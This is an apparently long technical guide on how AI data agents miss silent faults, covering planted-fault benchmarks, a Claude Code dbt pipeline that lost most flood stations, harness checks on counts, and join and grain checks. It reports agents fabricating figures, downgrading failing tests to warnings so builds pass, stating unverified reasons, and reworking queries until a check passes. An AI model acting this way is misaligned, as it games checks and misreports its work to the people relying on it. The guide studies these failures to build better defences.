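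Here the agents' main failure was not noticing that the data was incomplete. They accepted it when they first saw it and built on it. *AgentCheck* (2026), another test with planted faults, had similar results. All five of its agents did worst on stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty replies, which carry no error code. When the researchers asked for India's current population and planted the 2011 census figure, three agents presented it as current, while the other two read the year beside it and gave the latest figure.

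### Why the retry figures do not show that retrying causes honesty

Kaynar and colleagues also counted how often agents repeated a call that had visibly failed, looking only at faults that retrying could not fix.

| Retries | Honest failure | Fabricated | Correct | Runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–1 | 34.3% | 20.7% | 45.1% | 1,322 |
| 2 | 69.0% | 11.9% | 19.0% | 84 |
| 3 or more | 82.2% | 7.0% | 10.9% | 129 |

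The kind of fault could explain both how often agents retried and how often they fabricated, so these results don't establish that agents should be made to retry. The agents chose how often to retry, and their choice depended on the fault. Partial data never looks like a failed call, so an agent that receives it sees no failure to retry. Those runs, which have the highest fabrication rate, are therefore concentrated in the top row. A permission error prompts retries and is also hard to mistake for data.

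The study has some direct evidence for this reading. When a tool refused access, fabrication stayed between 11% and 15% no matter how many times agents retried. If retrying made agents honest, the rate should have fallen there too. For partial and malformed data, agents repeated the faulty call more than once in only 55 of 609 runs, too few to show whether repeating it helps. Settling the question would require assigning the number of retries at random. Retrying also did little for accuracy, since these faults never go away. Agents that retried three or more times were correct in only 10.9% of runs.

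### Corrupt input files

In the experiments described so far, the fault was in a tool's reply. *BioAgent Bench* (Fa, Čuljak and colleagues, 2026) instead corrupted the input files of ten bioinformatics pipelines, which turn raw biological data such as DNA readings into tables of results. The researchers read the logs to see whether the agent flagged the problem and whether it carried on. The paper does not name the model used in these runs, but its tests of run-to-run stability used GPT-5.2. OpenAI has since released stronger models.

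The agent noticed the corruption in seven of the ten tasks. In six of those, the researchers had replaced about 90% of the letters in the DNA or RNA readings with N, the symbol for an unreadable letter, and set every quality score to zero. In the seventh, they had changed every entry in a table of gene activity to 777. The three corruptions it missed were a results table full of uninformative constants, a set of scrambled family records, and four bacterial genomes with 1,600 letters inserted at random places.

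Fa and colleagues say that a human practitioner would typically notice this kind of corruption easily, even when the file still loads. That seems right for the constants and the family records, which contradicted the task description, but more doubtful for 1,600 letters scattered through genomes millions of letters long.

What the agent did after noticing varied more.

- In the gene-activity task it identified the bad data and stopped, which is the behavior the researchers wanted.
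- In a task comparing a yeast grown in two conditions, the readings were unusable and it exited early.
- In three tasks, among them one that looks for mutations in evolved bacteria, it flagged the corruption and carried on anyway, typically by trying a different analysis or downloading reference data.
- In a task that counts RNA molecules, it flagged the corruption and kept going until a later tool failed.

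The agent noticed the fault in seven tasks but went on with the analysis in at least four of them. This may be partly because its instructions were to try to derive missing or ambiguous inputs with other tools, and included nothing about stopping when the data were bad. Working around a corrupt file can be sensible if the agent tells the user. But these tasks required a results file with fixed columns, which has no obvious place for a warning, and a program that reads the file will not read the agent's messages.

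When the agent didn't notice the corruption, the result was worse. It searched the scrambled family records for the mutation behind three siblings' cystic fibrosis and gave a wrong answer. The agent ran each task only once, and detecting corruption in seven out of ten tasks is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

### Messy tables

*RADAR* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used data closer to the average business table than corrupt genomes are. It started from 53 questions about clean public tables and planted one type of error at a time, in at most 10% of the rows. A cell might be empty, hold a placeholder such as 9999, or give a resting heart rate of 220. The same weight might appear as "22 lbs" in one row and "22 pounds" in another, or a journey might end before it began. Anyone who ignored the error would get a wrong answer or no answer.

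These are the shares of exactly right answers when the models could run code.

| Model | Clean | Missing | Placeholder | Implausible | Inconsistent format | Contradictory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 100% | 50.9% | 54.7% | 83.3% | 79.2% | 41.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.9% | 73.6% | 54.7% | 64.6% | 73.6% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9% | 39.6% | 47.2% | 64.6% | 64.2% | 48.2% |
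| GPT-4.1 | 98.1% | 37.7% | 41.5% | 60.4% | 73.6% | 30.4% |

All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, and OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek have since released much stronger ones, but the order of difficulty among error types is still informative. Three of the four did worst on contradictions, where each value looks normal and the error appears only when one compares columns or rows.

A single score cannot show whether a model missed an error or saw it and handled it badly. There are hints of both. Gu and colleagues found that models ran generic routines, such as dropping every row with a missing value, without working out what was wrong. This works when the row should be dropped, and o4-mini got 67.6% of those cases right, compared with 44.8% when it had to work out the correct value from other cells. In one case involving missing data, o4-mini's code computed the right average, 52,786 nurses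 per state, but the model then redid the calculation in its own reasoning and submitted 51,738.

*Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) separates noticing errors from acting on them. In 154 cases, the researchers gave three systems either the original table, the same table with its errors marked, or a table with the errors already repaired. Marking the errors changed accuracy only slightly, but accuracy was 39.0 to 59.1 percentage points higher with repaired tables than with marked ones. Acting on errors therefore seems to be the larger obstacle on messy tables, because a model shown which cell is wrong still has to choose whether to drop it, replace it or leave it alone.

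### Whether it helps to tell the agent to look

The easiest remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt, but the results are mixed. Kaynar and colleagues told their agents to report unavailable data and never to fabricate a value. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, and from 15% to 6% on permission errors. It did not improve on partial data, where it went from 38% to 40%. An agent cannot follow an instruction to report missing data if it does not detect that data are missing.

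Letting the agent write out its reasoning helped more with partial data, where removing that step raised the fabrication rate from 38% to 52%. Adding a second, stronger model to supervise the agent and test its final answer lowered the overall rate to 10.8%. The partial-data rate fell only to 32.1%, because the supervisor stepped in only after an error appeared, and in 224 of 324 partial-data runs it never did. Testing the final answer can also miss the problem, since a total computed from half the rows matches the rows the agent received.

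Tao and Yin compared telling a model to check its answer with running the task again. In one attempt with a planted fault, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 89% of 118 tasks right. With a second attempt from scratch, it got all of them right. When the model was instead given its first answer on the second attempt and told to check it against the source, it got 90% right, and adding a checklist of ranges, units, labels and denominators raised this to 97%.

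The comparison with verification makes repetition look better than it is, because the fault occurred only once and a second attempt usually read correct data whatever the prompt said. A wrong join in saved code or a corrupt file on disk would still be there on the second attempt. The scoring program also seems to have been too harsh on the verified answers. In a separate set of 20 tasks with planted faults, it marked 80% of the answers correct, while human readers accepted all 20. The experiment does support the conclusion that the instruction to verify added no clear benefit beyond a second look at the data.

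In the Radar table benchmark, every model's prompt listed all five kinds of error and asked the model to address them. The benchmark therefore cannot measure the effect of this warning, and an agent given an ordinary request might do worse than the models in the table above.

More specific information can determine whether a model catches an error, at least when its task is to judge an answer. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, studied a research assistant in use at the Pilsudski Institute in New York. Its search tools worked correctly, but their printed output left out facts such as a cap on the number of results. In one test, models checking the assistant's answers accepted wrong ones 90 times out of 90. When the output included the missing facts, they rejected the wrong answers all 90 times.

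This is compatible with the finding that marked errors barely help. A model only has to detect that something is missing to reject an answer, but it also has to work out where order 1003 belongs before it can produce the right revenue for the shop.

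## Checking what the pipeline read in

Anything a pipeline fails to read is missing from every table it builds, so the first checks belong where the data come in. The tests with planted faults showed that agents often accept partial data as complete, and agents can also lose data when no fault is planted.

### A passing build with most of the stations missing

In March 2026, Robin Moffatt asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to build a pipeline he had already built by hand, and he reported the results in *Claude Code isn’t going to replace data engineers (yet)* (Moffatt, 2026). The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic has released stronger models since. The data came from the UK Environment Agency's flood-monitoring API, which has three main kinds of record. A station is a place on a river, a measure is one quantity recorded there, such as the water level, and a reading is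 the value of a measure at one time.

The agent had to use dbt, a tool that builds tables from SQL files and runs tests on them. Moffatt's prompt linked to two of his own posts about the data, listed the features he wanted, and told the agent to rerun the build and fix errors until it passed. The build passed, including 26 tests of the data and two of the code.

However, the script that loaded the stations had fetched only 1,493 of about 5,458, leaving out nearly three-quarters of the list. The tests on station identifiers checked that each loaded row had one and that it was unique, so they couldn't detect rows that were never loaded. Moffatt notes that the gap shows up only when somebody wonders why so many readings have no matching station.

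The script had asked for at most 2,000 stations. Claude blamed a silent API limit of 2,000 items per response, but this doesn't fit well, because such a limit would give 2,000 rows, not 1,493. In a session that Moffatt excerpts, the agent asked the same API for up to 10,000 stations and counted 631 without coordinates. *Claude Code in action with dbt* (2026), Moffatt's log of another run with the same prompt, also has 631 stations without coordinates, in a table of 5,463. So the API probably returns the full list when asked. The cause of the loss remains unclear, but comparing two counts would have exposed it.

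The same script also crashed on its second run because it tried to create a table that already existed. Moffatt considers the crash silly and easy to fix, and the missing stations far worse.

Overall he thought the project was pretty good. The agent had separated cleaned source tables from tables for analysis, matched the keys correctly, and written code that adds new readings without rebuilding the whole table. It had kept a history of changes to stations, documented its work, and added tests for stale data. Some of its date logic was neater than his own. He recommends such agents to data engineers because they make the work much more productive, as long as an experienced engineer reviews the result.

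Moffatt had once missed data from the same API. In *Exploring UK Environment Agency data in DuckDB and Rill* (2025), he describes loading 500 readings, the API's default limit, and then noticing in a charting tool that they all came from one gauge on the River Dikler. When he requested the whole day, the database DuckDB first stopped with an error because the file exceeded its size limit. He raised the limit and got 170,841 readings. The agent still lost most of the stations, even though this account of a silent limit was in one of the two posts Moffatt linked in the prompt.

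*Evaluating Claude's dbt Skills* (2026) describes Moffatt's wider test, which also covered Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6. Language models graded each project on nine criteria. One run cut the station data by about 60%, and Moffatt says he would add a penalty for such errors if he revised the scoring again. He judged none of the projects ready for production.

### Settings that turn errors into missing data

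A pipeline can lose data without raising an error. In one of these sessions, the agent set `ignore_errors=true` in the code that reads the archive files, which makes DuckDB skip any row it can't parse. If 300 of 100,000 rows are malformed, the table has 99,700 rows and the run looks normal. The agent soon replaced this version, but only because its curly braces clashed with dbt's syntax.

Converting text to numbers can lose data in the same way. An ordinary cast stops with an error if the text isn't a number, while `try_cast` returns a null and continues. In the logged run, the next step removed every row with a null value, which deleted every unreadable reading. The code included a column to flag invalid values, but the filter removed all the rows it would have flagged. Anyone counting flagged rows in the finished table would find none and might conclude that the data were clean.

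Other bad values got through the filter. Some readings held the text "NaN" ("not a number"), which DuckDB converts to a special numeric value rather than a null. They passed the not-null test, and the agent found them only because it had also written a range test, which 1,880 readings failed. The agent decided to filter out the NaN values, but the failing readings also included a water level of −99 and a flow of −32.768, which its plan at that point did not mention. Both look like error codes. The second has the same digits as −32,768, the lowest number that a 16-bit integer can hold.

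A few readings contained two values, such as "0.770|0.688", and the agent's rule kept the first. Moffatt lists this among the good points, and it does keep the row from being discarded. But nothing in the code shows that the first value is the right one, and for a water level in meters, the two differ by 8 centimeters. The logged run kept the original text and a flag beside the number, so somebody could revisit the choice. The run also applied the rule to two stations listed as both active and suspended, and recorded them as active without a flag.

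### When a failed test may become a warning

A failed dbt test stops dbt from building the tables that depend on the tested one. In the excerpted session, the test that every station has coordinates failed for 631 stations. The agent planned to reduce the test to a warning, but first it queried the API directly. That query also found 631 stations without a latitude, so the pipeline had not lost the coordinates. The agent then reduced the test to a warning and wrote the reason beside it. It also wrote that these were newly commissioned or administrative stations, which the query had not established.

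An agent that has to keep working until the build passes can always make it pass by weakening the tests, so a reviewer should check every change that weakens a test. Such a change is justified if an independent count finds the same number of missing values at the source and the later tables don't need those values. For example, a station without coordinates still belongs in a table of average water levels, but it will be missing from a map. A test weakened to a warning also needs a limit above which it fails. In dbt, a test can give a warning at 631 missing values and fail above, say, 700. Without that limit, the build would still pass if a later load lost every coordinate.

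The logged run has a less justified case, in which 90 measures belonged to stations missing from the station table. The agent looked up some of their identifiers in its own database, reasoned that the stations might be decommissioned, and decided to reduce the test to a warning without querying the API. This test matters more than the one for coordinates because it would have exposed the truncated station list. With 3,965 stations missing, thousands of measures would have had no station, but the build would still have passed with only a warning.

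### Services that ignore or misread a request

Sometimes the loading code is correct, but the service returns results for a different query from the one it was sent. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo et al., 2026) shows this with four requests to a commercial service for finding people by job and company size. All four returned HTTP 200, the standard success code.

| Seniority requested | Company size requested | People found |
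| --- | --- | --- |
| vp | 51,200 | 28,417 |
| vice_president | 51,200 | 0 |
| vp | 51-200 | 160,884 |
| vp | no limit | 160,884 |

The service lists vice presidents only as "vp", so the second request found nobody. The size range also needs a comma, and when the request used a hyphen instead, the service ignored the size limit and returned the same count as with no limit. A pipeline would load 160,884 people, most of them from companies of the wrong size.

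Li and colleagues tested what agents do with an empty result by asking questions such as how many engineers work at US companies. The true answers are in the millions, but the service didn't recognize the obvious search terms. The study used twelve models, including DeepSeek V3.1, Grok 4.6, Mistral Large and Amazon's Nova Pro; DeepSeek has since released stronger models. In 94 runs the agent ended up with no rows. It tried a different value in only 11 of them and never recovered a correct result. In 41% of the 94 runs the user received a false negative, such as a statement that nobody works in engineering at US companies, and in 28% it came without any caveat. In 12% the agent invented a figure.

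Retrying failed because the agents tried synonyms. For information security staff, they tried "security", "cybersecurity" and "infosec", but the service categorizes these people under "it". One agent dropped the filter and received 42.6 million rows. These percentages apply only to runs where the service had already failed silently, on tasks chosen to cause such failures, so they are not failure rates for ordinary requests.

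The remedy was to list the accepted values in the machine-readable description of the service instead of giving one example in a sentence. For the worst-documented filter, this reduced failures from 88 of 88 attempts to 0 of 89. A validator can also use the list to reject wrong values before they reach the service. When the researchers sent faulty requests to 27 vendors, all 111 requests that broke a machine-readable rule produced an error, while 44 of the 61 that broke a rule stated only in prose failed silently. Monid's validator produced 110 of those 111 errors. Monid is a company that relays requests to the vendors, and the researchers are affiliated with it. The result therefore shows that validation works when the rules are available, but it doesn't show that some vendors handle errors better than others.

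Validation can't detect an error when the agent changes the request to a different but valid one. One car-sales service described its condition filter as "used or new" but also accepted a code for certified pre-owned cars. When the models were asked for certified pre-owned cars, they requested "used" ones in all 23 attempts and got a plausible list of the wrong cars. Somebody has to compare the request with the task to notice the error.

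### Counts that have to add up

A single response does not show that a filter was ignored, but a few extra queries can. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) uses the fact that the records matching a filter and those matching its opposite must together make up the full set. Suppose a catalog holds 400 tissue samples, of which 250 passed quality control, and 100 of those 250 are tumors.

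| Query | Correct service | Service that ignores the tumor filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passed, and is a tumor | 100 | 250 |
| Passed, and is not a tumor | 150 | 250 |
| Passed | 250 | 250 |

The first two counts should add up to the third. With the correct service they do, but with the faulty one they add up to 500 instead of 250. Dip and colleagues repeat the test for each condition in the query, which takes two extra queries per condition.

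Missing values can cause a false alarm. If ten of the samples that passed have no recorded type, a database following SQL's rules counts them neither as tumors nor as non-tumors. The counts might then be 100 and 140, which add up to ten fewer than the 250 samples that passed, although the answer of 100 is right. A third query that counts samples with no type fixes this, but the researchers' check doesn't include one.

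They ran the check on seven open models, including gpt-oss-120b, Llama 4 Maverick and Nemotron 3 Ultra, with faults planted in a catalog like this one. The check ran in the harness, the ordinary software that executes the model's tool calls. They then compared several ways of handling a failed check.

| What the harness did | Wrong answers | Range across models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ran no check | 74.0% | 32–87% |
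| Warned the model | 70.1% | 19–87% |
| Warned it, and the prompt allowed "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 0–59% |
| Withheld the count | 1.7% | 0–3.7% |

The warning alone barely helped, even though the agents noticed it. In runs with an earlier version of the warning, their stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. The agents still gave a number, apparently because the task asked for one. Permission to abstain made a large difference when combined with the warning but almost none without it. This agrees with the earlier finding that an instruction to report missing data doesn't help an agent that hasn't detected any.

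Withholding works because the model can no longer choose to report an unverified count. When a query fails the check, the harness sends it once more. If the check fails again, the harness removes the count from the response and accepts only a count that has passed. After rejecting two unverified answers, the harness itself reports that the count cannot be determined, so the failure is no longer silent. The 1.7% is therefore partly a result of the design, and it comes from abstaining rather than finding the right count. With faults present, the harness gave no count in 95.8% of runs, and correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. On tasks without a fault, accuracy stayed at 84.9%.

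Hiding counts that fail verification also matters. When the harness accepted only verified counts but still showed the agent the failed ones, 8.8% of answers were wrong, often because the agent kept changing the query until a count passed and then reported it.

Stronger models were not safer without the check. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a wrong count in 89.4% of faulty runs, which was above the open models' average. A warning reduced this to 11.3% but lowered the model's accuracy on fault-free tasks from 98.6% to 77.8%. When withholding was used, Sol gave no wrong answers on faulty tasks and made no mistakes on fault-free ones. GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna were still wrong in more than half of the faulty runs after a warning. OpenAI has since released stronger models.

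Some faults keep the sums consistent and pass the check. If the service matches only the beginning of a word, a search for "tumor" may also count ten samples labeled "tumor-adjacent". The service then returns 110 tumors and 140 others, which still add up to 250. A service that searches only part of its records also passes if it always searches the same part, so this check would not have found Moffatt's missing stations. The check also can't test a condition that the agent forgot to send. On six fault types that the researchers wrote after finalizing the method, withholding failed counts reduced wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%. The researchers also let the harness repair failed counts by recalculating them another way, but 49 of these repairs were wrong and labeled "verified".

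Ignored filters are common outside the laboratory. Dip and colleagues sent slightly misnamed filters to 15 public research services, and ten ignored at least one filter and returned the unfiltered count. ChEMBL, a database of chemical compounds, returned 2,921,148 instead of 4,225. A simpler check, rejecting any request with a parameter that isn't on the service's published list, catches most such cases. The researchers gave agents documentation for nine of these services with one filter name changed. This check alone reduced wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.0%, and the full set of checks did no better. Correct answers rose from 3.5% to 70.8%, most likely because the error message listed the allowed names, so the agent could correct its request.

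### Values in the wrong unit

A table can have all its rows and still hold values that are ten times too large. In *How to build robust data pipelines with AI*, a post by the database company MotherDuck, an agent had to load daily maximum temperatures at US weather stations and report the average and the highest. The prompt named no year, but the agent hard-coded 2024 and loaded only that year. The pipeline ran without crashing and reported an average of 179.6 and a maximum of 8,078. The source stores temperatures as whole numbers in tenths of a degree Celsius, so 151 means 15.1 degrees, and the agent had not divided by ten. The model was Claude Opus 4.8, according to MotherDuck's *Writing robust data pipelines with AI* (2026), a talk on the same example, and the prompt was deliberately careless.

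Dividing by ten gives a believable average of about 18 degrees, but the highest reading is still 807.8. The agent had ignored the column where the source marks readings that failed its quality checks. MotherDuck has the pipeline write to a temporary table first and publish it only if every value lies between −90 and 60 degrees, slightly beyond the world records. This check catches both mistakes. It would miss a faulty reading of 35 degrees or a file of winter temperatures in Fahrenheit, since 50 is a possible temperature in either unit.

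Units can also differ within a column. Moffatt's table of readings lists water levels of 0.637 and 2.982 side by side. Their identifiers end in "mASD" (meters above a local gauge's zero) and "mAOD" (meters above the national reference level), so comparing or averaging them directly is not valid. The project had also dropped a source column named `datumOffset`, which, judging by its name, would probably help convert one to the other.

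### The checks in order

The order matters because each check covers only the data that reached it. The share of missing coordinates among 1,493 stations, for example, gives no information about the other 3,965.

1. **Expected count.** Compare the number of rows loaded with a figure that the loading code didn't produce. A count or sum computed at the source for this purpose is called a control total. It may come from the service's own total, from the publisher, or, as a rougher guide, from the previous load. Another table can also supply a minimum. In Moffatt's 2025 data the measures referred to about 4,600 different stations, so a list of 1,493 could not have been complete.

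2. **Last page reached.** Many services deliver long lists in pages, and the code should continue until the service indicates that there are no more. A common shortcut is to stop at the first page that is shorter than requested. This fails when a service silently limits the page size, as six of the 14 that Dip and colleagues could test did. Code that requests 5,000 rows from a service with a limit of 1,000 gets 1,000, takes that for the last page and stops. An identifier that appears on two pages is another warning sign, because the list may have shifted during the download and other rows may be missing.

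3. **Rows rejected.** Count the records in the file and the rows in the table, and make the run fail if they differ without an explanation. Counting lines isn't always enough, because a cell can contain a line break. DuckDB can store the rows it rejects in a separate table, where somebody can read them. A reader can also lose a row without rejecting it, by taking the first record of a file without a header for the column names.

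4. **Null rate before and after conversion.** Measure this before any filter removes rows. If 0.5% of the values are empty in the file and 3% are null after conversion, then 2.5% held text that the code could not convert. Listing the most frequent of those texts usually shows whether they are placeholders, numbers with a comma, or two values in one cell. Count NaN values separately, since a test for nulls can miss them.

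5. **Units and ranges.** Look up the unit in the source's documentation, then check the lowest, middle and highest value for each unit separately. The extremes expose error codes such as −99. The middle value is better at exposing a wrong unit, especially next to a figure from elsewhere, such as a published average for the same place and month.

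## Checking joins, filters and totals

A pipeline can lose or multiply rows when it joins tables, even if its inputs are complete. Zanoli and colleagues attributed 442 mismatched columns to the agent they audited, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The wrong type of join caused 157 of these mismatches (36%). Typically, an inner join dropped valid rows, or a full outer join, which keeps the unmatched rows of both tables, created spurious ones. The 36% is a share of mismatched columns rather than of separate mistakes, because one wrong join can corrupt several columns.

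The reference queries in benchmark answer keys also contain errors. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) lists wrong or missing joins and mishandled missing data among them. One query miscounted movies without ratings.

### How many rows a join returns

Because an inner join returns one row per matching pair, a key value k that occurs L(k) times on the left and R(k) times on the right produces L(k) × R(k) rows. The size of the whole output is the sum of these products:

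rows returned = Σ L(k) × R(k), over all key values k

*BaCon* (2026), a paper on answering counting queries efficiently, uses the same fact to compute the size of a join without building it. A reviewer can do the same by counting the rows per key value in each table.

L(k) and R(k) are the numbers of rows with key value k in the left and right tables. In an inner join, if R(k) is 0, the left rows with that key are dropped. If R(k) is 1, each appears once in the output. If R(k) is 3, each appears three times, which is called a fan-out. The output's row count therefore differs from the left table's by Σ L(k) × (R(k) − 1), summed over the keys in the left table. Missing matches lower this sum and extra matches raise it, so they can cancel and leave the row count unchanged.

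A join without a key pairs every row of one table with every row of the other. That is how two top-five rankings became the 25-row table that Yan and colleagues described. A filler value can cause a similar problem in a join that has a key. If 300 orders and 200 customer records all have "unknown" as their key, those rows alone produce 60,000 rows of output. Null keys on both sides multiply the same way in pandas, which matches them with each other.

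*A Decade of Systems for Human Data Interaction* (2025) notes that aggregating over joins that repeat rows can corrupt statistics. Row counts and sums go up, and averages shift toward the repeated rows. The minimum, the maximum and the number of distinct values stay the same, so a range test won't detect the repetition.

### Two errors that cancel

Suppose the shop has four orders: 100 from customer A, 250 from B, 75 from C, and 100 from a guest with no customer identifier. The customers table lists A twice, both times in the North, and lists B and C once each, in the South. The agent writes an inner join.

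| Customer | Orders | Customer records | Rows returned | Amount before | Amount after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 2 | 2 | 100 | 200 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 250 | 250 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 75 | 75 |
| none | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 4 | 525 | 525 |

The output has the same row count and total as the source, but it counts A's order twice and leaves out the guest's. The regional report gives 200 for the North, but only 100 can be attributed to that region using the customers table.

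| Check | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Row count, source against output | 4 and 4, passes |
| Total amount, source against output | 525 and 525, passes |
| No nulls in the output | Passes |
| dbt's `relationships` test from orders to customers | Passes |
| `customer_id` is unique in the customers table | Fails, A occurs twice |
| Anti-join, orders with no matching customer | Finds one order, worth 100 |

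An anti-join query returns the rows of one table that have no match in another. Each of the last two checks finds one of the two errors, and the other checks find neither.

The `relationships` test misses the guest's order, which has no customer identifier. The test checks that each customer identifier in the orders table exists in the customers table, but dbt's *About data tests property* explains that the test leaves out nulls, as foreign keys in databases do. To catch the guest's order, the orders table needs a separate `not_null` test.

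Totals per customer would also show both errors, but only while the table still has a customer column. The finished report has two rows, North and South, and the orders file has no regions to compare them with. The uniqueness test and the anti-join can still find the errors at that point because they check the inputs.

The amounts cancel exactly only by chance, though this is more likely if the shop sells a subscription at a single price. Row counts cancel much more easily, because any lost row can offset any extra one. A left join on the same data would have returned five rows totaling 625, and both simple comparisons would have failed.

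### Keys that don't match and filters that drop nulls

Two tables can contain the same customers but fail to match because their customer IDs have different formats. Ma and colleagues spent about two months interviewing six companies that were building data agents, and found that inconsistent identifiers across databases were a recurring difficulty. For example, a book might be `bid_123` in one database and have another prefix, or none, in the next.

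When two join columns have different types, the query often fails with an error. PostgreSQL, for example, raises one if a query compares a text column with an integer column. The agent can then introduce a silent error while fixing the visible one. If the agent converts both columns to text, "00123" will not match "123". If it converts both to integers, the two will match, even if they belong to different customers.

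In pandas, a single order without a customer can make an inner join return an empty table. By default, pandas stores a column of whole numbers as decimals if one value is missing, so customer 7 becomes 7.0. If the code then converts the column to text, "7.0" does not match "7" in the other table.

Filters can silently drop rows with null values. In SQL, the condition `status <> 'cancelled'` removes cancelled orders and every order with no recorded status, because a comparison with a null is never true. The equivalent filter in pandas keeps the orders with no status by default. An agent that translates a pipeline between SQL and pandas can therefore change the result without changing the condition.

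A filter can also undo a left join. Suppose a left join keeps orders without a customer, giving them a null region, and the code then excludes a test region with `region <> 'Test'`. The filter also removes all the unmatched orders, as an inner join would, but a reviewer who searches the code for inner joins won't find one. A safer check is to count the rows each filter removes, grouped by value, with nulls as their own group. If the cancellation filter removed 40 cancelled orders and 12 with no status, somebody has to decide what to do with the 12.

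It can help to list a query's joins and filters separately from its code. *Bridging Global Intent with Local Details* (2025) describes one model-written query that wrongly used an inner join between a table of schools and a table of test scores, and another that filtered for a city called "Fres". The researchers converted each query into a plan that spelled out every join type and filter condition, and the model then corrected its query. They chose these cases to illustrate their method, not to measure how often it works.

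### Finding fan-out without reading the data

Counting rows finds a fan-out only in data that has already arrived. *Grain Theory* (Karayannidis, 2026) shows how to tell from the structure of the tables whether a join can multiply rows. For an ordinary table, the grain is a minimal key, a set of columns that identifies each row but would not if any column were removed. Once the grain of each source table is declared, fixed rules give the grain after every operation.

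| Operation | Grain of the result |
| --- | --- |
| Filtering rows | Unchanged |
| Grouping and summing | The grouping columns, minus any that the others determine |
| Joining on a shared key | The first table's grain, plus any columns of the second table's grain that are not in the join key |

The "first" table in the join rule is the one whose grain includes fewer of the join columns. If the tables are swapped, the rule can return an unnecessary column. The rule also assumes that, apart from the join key, neither table's grain determines columns in the other's.

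In the shop example, the grain of the orders table is `order_id`, meaning it has one row per order, and the grain of the customers table is `customer_id`. Joining the tables on `customer_id` matches each order to at most one customer, so the result still has one row per order.

In Karayannidis's main example, a join inflates the totals. One table has revenue per customer, channel and date, and another has units sold per customer, product and date. A report needs both figures per customer and date, so the code joins the tables on customer and date and then sums. The rule gives the joined table a grain of customer, channel, date and product, which is finer than that of either input. If a customer used two channels and bought three products on one day, the join returns six rows for that day, and the report shows three times the true revenue and twice the true units.

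A small test can easily miss this. If the test data has only one channel and one product per customer and date, the join returns one row for each customer and date, and both sums are correct. Summing each table to one row per customer and date before joining them prevents the error.

An algorithm called CalcG applies the rules at each step from the sources to the final table. It can identify the first join that makes the grain finer than that of the table the pipeline started from. In the example, the last step groups by customer and date, so the final table has the intended grain even though its sums are wrong. Checking only the final grain would miss the error, so one has to compare the result of the join with its inputs.

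That comparison also flags some harmless joins, such as the ordinary join of orders to customers, because one row per order is finer than one row per customer. This possible fan-out is harmless if the report sums order amounts, but it would inflate a sum of the customers' credit limits. Somebody still has to check which column the code adds up after a flagged join.

Thinking about grain can also expose errors that don't involve a join. Karayannidis describes an anonymized bug from a real pipeline. Every day the source sent a full list of the lines in each order, and removed lines stopped appearing. The pipeline kept the latest version of each line. If Monday's list had lines 1 and 2 and Tuesday's had only line 2, the pipeline still showed line 1 as active. It should have kept only the lines in the order's latest list, because each new list replaced the whole order.

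### What the grain rules miss

The rules use the declared grain without checking the rows. In the example with the canceling errors, the customers table is declared to have one row per customer, so under the rules the join keeps one row per order, even though A has a second record. The theory also doesn't model missing keys, so it would miss both errors.

Karayannidis acknowledges both limits and recommends profiling the source data to confirm that it has the declared grain. This check is necessary because warehouses such as Snowflake and Databricks let people declare a key without enforcing it. Karayannidis treats it as a one-time check, but repeating it on every load is safer because a later load can add a duplicate, for example when a source delivers the same file twice.

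The proof checker Lean has verified 356 theorems and lemmas for the theory, which rest on 55 assumptions. Karayannidis also tested the join rule in PostgreSQL on 22,303 join configurations, and none of the 73,818 checks failed. So the rule computes the right grain when the inputs are as declared. These tests do not measure how many errors the rule would find in agents' pipelines or how many false alarms it would raise.

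*Pipeline Denotational Design* (Karayannidis, 2026), a companion paper, describes a study that would help answer this. The study compares pipelines that an agent codes directly with pipelines that also go through a grain checker or a formal proof. In August 2026, the tools were in production use, but the measurements were still in progress.

Karayannidis also argues that comparing totals with the source is a poor substitute, because it may reveal a wrong total months later without locating the faulty join. This is a fair criticism of a single comparison at the end of a long pipeline, but it applies much less if the pipeline compares totals after each join.

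### Accepting a joined table

A reviewer can run the following checks on a finished pipeline, and software can run them while the agent works. The checks are in this order because the third and fourth use figures from the second.

| Check | A fault it catches | A fault it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Key uniqueness | A customer listed twice | One customer listed under two identifiers |
| 2. Unmatched rows on both sides | An order with no customer | An order matched to the wrong customer |
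| 3. Row growth | A join on only part of a key | Rows that a filter removed before the join |
| 4. Control totals, overall and by group | An amount counted twice | The right amount in a category nobody totaled |
| 5. Hand-traced sample | A misread business rule | A fault that affects very few rows |

**Key uniqueness.** Every table that should have one row per key needs a check that lists any repeated key values. In pandas, `validate="m:1"` makes a merge stop with an error if the right-hand table repeats a key. *Validating a merge* recommends always setting `validate`, which is off by default. The value `"m:m"` checks nothing, because it accepts any number of matches.

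If the database can enforce the key, the agent should declare it as a constraint, so that a second record for A causes an error. *Schemas That Hold* (2026) found that a coding agent usually chose correct keys for scientific tables but often left them unenforced, and that its design changed between runs. The study used one agent and one prompt, and a prompt that asked for constraints might have produced better results. The test should also cover the whole table, because in the same study a profile based on a sample showed no nulls in a table that had 495.

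**Unmatched rows.** Count the orders without a customer and add up their amounts, since one missing order may be worth more than a thousand others. Then count the customers without an order. Some customers never buy anything, but a sudden rise suggests that orders are missing or that the format of the identifiers has changed. This SQL query does the first half and, for the four orders above, returns 1 and 100:

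```sql
SELECT count(*), sum(o.amount)
FROM orders o
LEFT JOIN customers c ON o.customer_id = c.customer_id
WHERE c.customer_id IS NULL;
```

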